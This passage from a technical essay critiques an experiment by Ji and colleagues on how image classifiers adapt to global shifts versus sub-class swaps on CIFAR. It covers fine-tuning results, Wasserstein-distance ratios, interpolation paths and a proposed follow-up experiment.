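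When only the proportions of known sub-populations change, the features may hardly need to change. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found that full fine-tuning left the separation between subgroups in a network's features close to that of the pretrained model, whatever the subgroup proportions in the training data. This result concerns reweighting, and is further evidence that reweighting and replacement require very different changes to a network.

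Some global shifts, however, are hard to repair. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) trained a small transformer to recognise handwritten letters, then rotated the pictures by 25 degrees and added noise. It adapted the network by making low-rank changes to the attention layers and retraining the output layer, using 25 shifted pictures per letter. Networks that had trained longer on the original letters adapted more slowly and ended up worse on the shifted ones, although they were still good at the originals. How much a network must change to meet a shift therefore depends partly on how long it trained beforehand.

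This makes it hard to infer the size of a shift from how far the weights move. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) argues that the change in a transformer's normalisation weights is proportional to the shift in the data. But it derives this by assuming that the two quantities are proportionally comparable across datasets, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

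The choice of target examples also matters. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, small adapters recovered most of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on physical simulations. When the 1,000 target examples favoured breadth, the remaining gap in error grew from 0.0024 to 0.0043 as the shift became harder. When they favoured depth, the gap shrank from 0.0025 to 0.0009. An engineer using the gap to judge which shift required more change to the network would have reached opposite conclusions from the two samples.

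## A direct comparison on CIFAR: global shifts and swapped sub-classes

Testing the size claim requires exposing the same networks to both a global shift and a swap of sub-classes. *Seq-to-Final*, the paper in which Ji and colleagues make the claim, comes close to doing this. Its main question is how a model should use older data when data changes in steps and only the latest step matters. But it also reports results for red tints, rotations and new sub-classes side by side, with the same number of training images in each case.

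### Five sequences of four steps

Each sequence has 6,000 labelled training pictures at the first and third steps and 4,000 at the second and fourth, divided equally among the label classes. The score is accuracy on separate test pictures that match the last step. The sub-class sequence uses the 20 label classes of CIFAR-100, and the other sequences use the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Sequence | First step | Second step | Third step | Last step |
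|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tint | None | +30 | +60 | +90 |
| Conditional rotation | None | 30° | 60° | 90° |
| Corruption, label flip, rotation | Original | Noise | Noise, new labels | Noise, new labels, rotation |
| Rotation, corruption, label flip | Original | Rotation | Rotation, noise | Rotation, noise, new labels |
| Sub-classes (for "vehicle") | Bicycles, motorcycles | Bicycles, motorcycles, pick-up trucks | Pick-up trucks, buses, one original kind | Pick-up trucks, buses, trains |

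By the end of the sub-class sequence, none of the original sub-classes is left.

Ji and colleagues trained 12 networks, using four sizes each of plain convolutional networks, DenseNets and ResNets. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, while a ResNet adds each block's input to its output. All the networks started from random weights, which avoids the overlap with pretraining data that complicates Lee and colleagues' results on BREEDS.

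The comparison covers 16 methods. Some train one model on all four steps together. Others train on the first three steps pooled and then fine-tune on the last. A third group uses the order of the steps, for example by fine-tuning on one step after another, or by training a separate network for each step with a penalty for differing from its neighbours. For reference, the comparison also includes a baseline trained from scratch on only the 4,000 pictures from the last step and an oracle trained on 20,000 pictures of the same kind.

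Their main conclusion is that methods that use the order do no better than pooling the older data and then fine-tuning. They found a similar result on real data, American school yearbook portraits from the 1930s to the 2000s that the model has to label as male or female. Fine-tuning step by step reached 94% accuracy on the most recent portraits, compared with 93% for pooling the older ones, retraining the output layer and then fine-tuning the whole model.

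### How much of the gap fine-tuning closes

The difference between the baseline and the oracle is the most that older data could be expected to contribute. These are the average accuracies over the 12 networks:

| Sequence | Baseline (%) | All steps pooled (%) | Pooled, then fine-tuned (%) | Oracle (%) | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red tint | 55 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 92 |
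| Sub-classes | 40 | 48 | 51 | 55 | 73 |
| Rotation, corruption, label flip | 54 | 19 | 61 | 66 | 58 |
| Corruption, label flip, rotation | 54 | 51 | 58 | 66 | 33 |
| Conditional rotation | 59 | 57 | 63 | 72 | 31 |

By these averages, the new sub-classes are harder than the red tint, which fits the size claim. But they are much easier than conditional rotation, which Ji and colleagues put in the same family.

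The results behind these averages differ sharply by type of network. In the four plain convolutional networks, fine-tuning reached 40% on the sub-class sequence, against 39% for the baseline and 48% for the oracle. In the eight DenseNets and ResNets, it reached 57%, against 40% for the baseline and 58% for the oracle, which closes about 94% of the gap between the two. Fine-tuning the same eight networks closed about 90% of the gap for the red tint, so the whole difference between the tint and the new sub-classes comes from the plain networks.

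The plain networks' trouble probably has more to do with training than with the sub-classes. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned them on one step after another, they averaged 49% on the last step, slightly above the oracle. Size alone doesn't explain the trouble, since the smallest DenseNet didn't have it despite having fewer weights than two of the plain networks.

The two mixed sequences show another problem with using these shares to measure the shift. Both combine the same three changes, end at the same distribution, and have identical baseline and oracle figures, but fine-tuning does better when the label flip comes last (61% instead of 58%). The share therefore depends on what the older data contains as well as on where the sequence ends. Retraining the output layer before fine-tuning raised the 61% to 64%, as one would expect after a label flip, but made no difference to the average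 for the new sub-classes.

In a further experiment with a single global rotation, the largest ResNet, a standard ResNet-18, trained on 16,000 upright pictures and then on 4,000 rotated by 30 degrees. It reached 62%, compared with 55% for the baseline and 71% for the oracle. On the sub-class sequence, the same network reached 57%, compared with 35% for the baseline and 58% for the oracle. It was therefore nine points below the oracle on the rotation but only one point below on the sub-class sequence. This fits the earlier argument that a convolutional network can't undo a rotation in its first layer, and it shows that a global shift isn't always easy to adapt to.

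### Small additions to a frozen network

Ji and colleagues come closest to limiting the size of the change with side-tuning, which freezes each trained block $B$ and adds the output of a new module $S$, so that the block computes $B(x) + S(x)$. $S$ is a single layer in one version and as large as the block in the other.

The summary table's score of 55% for one-layer side-tuning on the new sub-classes appears to be an averaging error. The results for individual networks average 49% over all 12, and 55% only if the four plain networks are left out. The figures for full fine-tuning and the oracle include those four. The one-layer average for the red tint has the same problem, since it is 68% in the summary table but about 66% over all 12 networks. If the 55% were right, one-layer side-tuning would equal the oracle and beat full fine-tuning by four points on the new sub-classes. That would count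 heavily against the size claim, because the smallest change would be the best one.

Using the same eight networks for both methods gives a fairer comparison:

| Sequence | One-layer side-tuning (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Cost of the restriction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, corruption, label flip | 62.8 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Red tint | 68.4 | 69.4 | 1.0 |
| Sub-classes | 54.9 | 56.9 | 2.0 |
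| Conditional rotation | 61.6 | 64.8 | 3.1 |
| Corruption, label flip, rotation | 55.3 | 59.4 | 4.1 |

The restriction lowers performance twice as much for the new sub-classes as for the tint, as expected from the size claim. However, the difference is a single point, and Ji and colleagues treat methods within two points of each other as tied. The largest drop is in the sequence that ends with a global rotation. The side modules sit beside every block, so these results don't show where in the network the change has to happen.

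### How far apart the pictures are

Ji and colleagues also tried to measure the shifts directly, without a classifier. They used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the cost of turning one set of pictures into the other by the cheapest possible matching:

$$W_2(A, B) = \sqrt{\min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, \lVert a_i - b_j \rVert^2}$$

Each set has a total weight of one, spread equally over its pictures, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight that the matching moves from picture $a_i$ to picture $b_j$. Suppose each picture is a single number, the old pictures are 0 and 2, and the new ones are 1 and 3. Matching 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 gives an average squared distance of 1, and the other matching gives 5, so the distance between the sets is 1.

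Before calculating it, Ji and colleagues reduced each picture to at most 100 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of pixel values that vary most. They then divided the distance between an earlier step and the final test pictures by the distance between the final training pictures and the same test pictures:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{W_2(\text{training pictures from an earlier step},\ \text{final test pictures})}{W_2(\text{final training pictures},\ \text{final test pictures})}$$

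The division is necessary because two samples differ even when they come from the same distribution. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) gives the extreme case of single-point samples. The true distance between the distribution and itself is zero, but the squared distance between the two samples averages twice the variance. A ratio of 1 therefore means the earlier pictures differ from the final ones no more than a fresh sample would.

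Ji and colleagues calculated the ratio for all pictures together, and again within each label class before averaging over the classes. In this table each cell lists the ratios for the first, second and third steps, in that order:

| Sequence | All pictures together | Within label classes |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, label flip, rotation | 1.69, 1.69, 1.69 | 1.68, 1.68, 1.61 |
| Rotation, corruption, label flip | 1.65, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.64, 1.13, 1.12 |
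| Conditional rotation | 1.12, 1.55, 1.53 | 1.13, 1.51, 1.47 |
| Red tint | 1.54, 1.28, 1.08 | 1.46, 1.24, 1.06 |
| Sub-classes | 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.01, 1.00 |

By this measure, replacing every sub-class in all 20 label classes has almost no effect. Ji and colleagues suggest that pictures of different sub-classes may have similar colours, perhaps because they share backgrounds. They also link the low ratios to the good results of fine-tuning on this sequence.

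The ratio is a poor measure of how hard a shift is for a classifier. Changing the labels doesn't change the pictures, so in the sequence that ends with a label flip, the ratio for the third step is 1.00 over all pictures and only 1.12 within label classes. But a model trained on all four steps of that sequence gets 19% right, because most of its training labels are out of date. The first step of the tint sequence has a higher ratio, 1.54, but the same kind of training comes within three points of the oracle there.

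Black corners also have a large effect. Pictures turned by 30 or 60 degrees have them, while upright pictures and those turned by 90 degrees fill the frame. In the conditional rotation sequence, the upright pictures of the first step are closer to the final pictures than those of the third step are, although the third step differs from the last by only 30 degrees.

### Why a ratio of 1.00 can hide a shift

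The distance between two samples from the same distribution acts as a noise floor, and a small shift disappears beneath it. If a shift moves every picture by the same amount $m$, and $F$ is the noise floor, then on average the squares add up, and

$$\text{ratio} \approx \sqrt{1 + (m/F)^2}$$

The red tint nearly fits this description and offers a check. Its ratios of 1.08, 1.28 and 1.54 correspond to shifts of 0.41, 0.80 and 1.17 times the noise floor. These are close to the proportions 1 : 2 : 3, as they should be, since those steps are 30, 60 and 90 units of red away from the last one. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the square on the distance between pictures, but these figures fit the standard definition well.)

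On the same scale, a ratio of 1.01 means a shift of about 0.14 times the noise floor, or a tint of roughly 10 units. Any tint below about 7 units would give a ratio that rounds to 1.00. This conversion is only rough for a swap of sub-classes, which moves different pictures in different directions, but it gives an idea of what the ratio can miss. A network might easily ignore a tint of 10, but an equally large change in pixel distance could consist of bus windows and train carriages that it has never seen.

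More pictures would improve the distance estimate only slowly. According to *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances*, the average error in the squared distance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/d}$ for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, when $d$ is at least 5 and nothing more is known about the distributions. With 100 dimensions, halving the error would take $2^{50}$ times as many pictures, or about a thousand trillion times. Real photographs may be less difficult than this worst case, since *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) proves that the rate can vary greatly with the distribution and the sample size. Still, *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance* (2020) notes that tests based on this distance lose power to detect a difference as dimensions increase. The comparison within label classes is harder still, because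 with 20 label classes it has only 200 to 300 training pictures per class at each step.

Ji and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They call the ratios a rough pixel-level estimate and point out that a good measure of difficulty would be much larger for label flips. They would also expect larger values for conditional rotations and sub-population shifts, because these shifts are harder to address. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes a ratio of 1.00 as proof that nothing has changed. But it relies on the size claim instead of supporting it, because it assumes that the swap is harder to address, and the evidence for that is still missing.

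They propose comparing the outputs of the network's intermediate layers instead of pixels. That would be more relevant, but an average distance might again show little, as it did in Su and colleagues' networks. A useful measure would have to show whether the network places buses nearer to another label class than to vehicles.

### Flat paths between old and new weights

Ji and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the final pictures along the straight line between the weights before and after the last round of training. They expect the curve to take one of three shapes. If the old weights were already good, accuracy starts high and stays fairly flat. If the network had to move to a quite different solution, accuracy falls and then rises. If accuracy rises sharply only near the end, the new solution is narrow, meaning that small changes to the weights would lower its accuracy.

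Many methods produced flat paths for the red tint and the new sub-classes. Ji and colleagues conclude that these sequences may contain little shift, so that a model trained on the older data already does well at the last step. When the last step was a label flip, the best methods produced a smooth S-shaped curve, with accuracy climbing as the predictions switched from the old labels to the new ones.

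With most methods, the ResNets produced a flat path in every sequence that did not end with a label flip. Apart from a drop near the start and a rise near the end, their accuracy hardly changed along the line. This was true even after conditional rotation, where fine-tuning left them far below the oracle. A flat path is therefore hard to interpret in the ResNets, because its shape seems to reflect the network's design at least as much as the shift.

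*What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* gives more general reasons for caution. It varied the starting weights, the data, the training procedure and the network, mostly with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ten runs per setting. The shape of the path did not reliably indicate the final accuracy, and the distance between the two sets of weights did not reliably predict whether the path had a barrier. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet consistently removed the barriers. Ji and colleagues' paths also start from trained weights, so some of their smoothness might appear after any shift. Accuracy can also stay level along a path whether the weights move a short distance or a long one.

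### Why the sub-class sequence does not settle the claim

The older data in the sub-class sequence already contains much of what the model needs. The vehicle class includes pick-up trucks and buses by the third step, so only trains are new at the end. If the sub-classes within each label class are equally common, the first three steps supply about 167 pictures of pick-up trucks and 100 of buses, out of 800 vehicle pictures in all, and the last step adds about 67 of each final sub-class. Good results on the final sub-classes therefore come partly from having trained on two of the three beforehand. In the tint sequence, by contrast, no picture in the first three steps has the final tint.

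When every test sub-class was new, Su and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 40 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and their AlexNet lost 35. If only a third of the test pictures had come from new sub-classes and the rest from familiar ones, the ResNet-18 would have lost 13 points and scored about 71%. So the flat paths and small gaps in *Seq-to-Final* are compatible with a severe loss of accuracy when all the sub-classes are replaced.

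The experiment also lacks the comparisons needed to test the two claims. Ji and colleagues never retrained only the output layer. The closest method retrains that layer first and then the whole network, so its final accuracy can't show whether the old features would have been enough. They also don't tabulate the pooled model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered.

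They also did not measure how far the weights moved in either case, though they suggested doing so for the flat paths in ResNets. In an appendix, they plotted the weights and layer outputs of one small network over time, but only for the sequence of corruption, label flip and rotation. They compared each model with a single oracle and concluded that the plots gave no insight because the choice of oracle was arbitrary. An oracle trained from a different random initialization could have reached the same accuracy with completely different weights.

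Finally, the sequences differ in more than the kind of shift. The sub-class sequence has twice as many label classes as the others, and so half as many target pictures per class. The strength of the tint is also an arbitrary choice.

### An experiment that would decide the question

No one seems to have used the benchmark to fill these gaps. The work became part of a doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Variation in Healthcare across Time and Providers using Machine Learning* (Ji, 2024). The faculty page of the first author, Christina Ji, who joined Hamilton College in 2026, still lists only the 2024 preprint.

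A direct test could use CIFAR-100, with two source sub-classes and two target sub-classes in each label class. Half of the 500 training pictures of each source sub-class would train the network from random weights. The other half would stay aside for the global shifts, so that no target picture had already appeared in the source. Each target would then have 500 training pictures per label class:

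- In the swap, all the pictures come from the two new sub-classes.
- In each global shift, the pictures come from the old sub-classes, after a tint, a blur, a rotation or some other transformation.
- In a control with no shift, the pictures are new photographs of the old sub-classes. This shows how far the weights move when nothing needs repair, much as the noise floor does for the Wasserstein distance.

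The global shifts have to be as harmful as the swap, or the result will depend on an arbitrary choice of strength. Su and colleagues' comparison of confidence, which matched corruptions to new sub-classes in this way, is a good example to follow. They tried 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths and averaged over every kind that could reach the required loss, because the single best match changed with the strengths they tried. Only 3 of the 15 qualified on their wildlife pictures, since most corruptions, even at the lowest strength, did more damage than the new species. CIFAR-100 could have the opposite problem, because a tint may never lower a network's accuracy by 40 points. Mixing old sub-classes into the target would make the swap milder and allow a match.

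A study of repair needs an oracle for each target as well as a matched loss, because a heavy blur destroys detail that no retraining can bring back, while a swap leaves the pictures sharp. A repair could count as successful if it closes, say, 90% of the gap between the unadapted network and the oracle for that target.

The next step is to restrict the retraining in different ways and find the smallest change that succeeds. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* applies this reasoning to physical simulations, using the amount of a network that must change to learn about the shift. According to the paper, adjusting the output statistics would be enough if two kinds of data differed only in the scale of features that the network already computes. The paper also includes a network trained from scratch for comparison. The CIFAR experiment needs the same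 control, because if training from random weights works equally well, the original network has not really been repaired.

The essential test of the location claim is to compare retraining only the output layer with retraining the whole model, with all the target pictures available in both cases. Training one block at a time would show where a change works best. *GeneralizeFormer* (2025) has already compared layers across all three families of shift. It generates new weights for each test distribution and measures how far each layer's weights move from the source weights. The lowest layers changed most under input-level shifts, and the middle layers changed more noticeably under feature-level shifts. Under output-level shifts, the high layers changed more, though the first layers changed too. But a separate model generates the new weights, so the distances reflect what that model has learned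 to do and may exceed the smallest change that would work.

To test the size claim, the experiment should report at least three quantities for each target: the number of adjustable weights, the number of labelled pictures and the distance the weights move. Low-rank changes of increasing rank would give the first, and smaller and smaller target samples the second. The distance needs more care because ordinary training often moves weights further than necessary. The experiment could penalise distance from the old weights and strengthen the penalty until accuracy falls below the threshold, which would estimate the shortest sufficient distance.

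If the swap needed more than every matched global shift on all three measures, the size claim would hold in a strong form. If it needed more than a tint but less than a rotation, which the results in *Seq-to-Final* make quite likely, the claim would hold only for global shifts that act on each pixel separately. The measures could also disagree if, for example, the swap needed more labelled pictures but no more adjustable weights. The experimenters would have to repeat the comparison with several random choices of sub-classes, since one awkward grouping, such as lawn-mowers with rockets, can change the result for a whole label class.

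Most of the tools for this comparison already exist. Ji and colleagues' code can build the sub-class swaps and the tints, lets users choose which layers to fine-tune, and has some support for low-rank changes. Their networks are small enough that they trained many of them on graphics cards from 2017.
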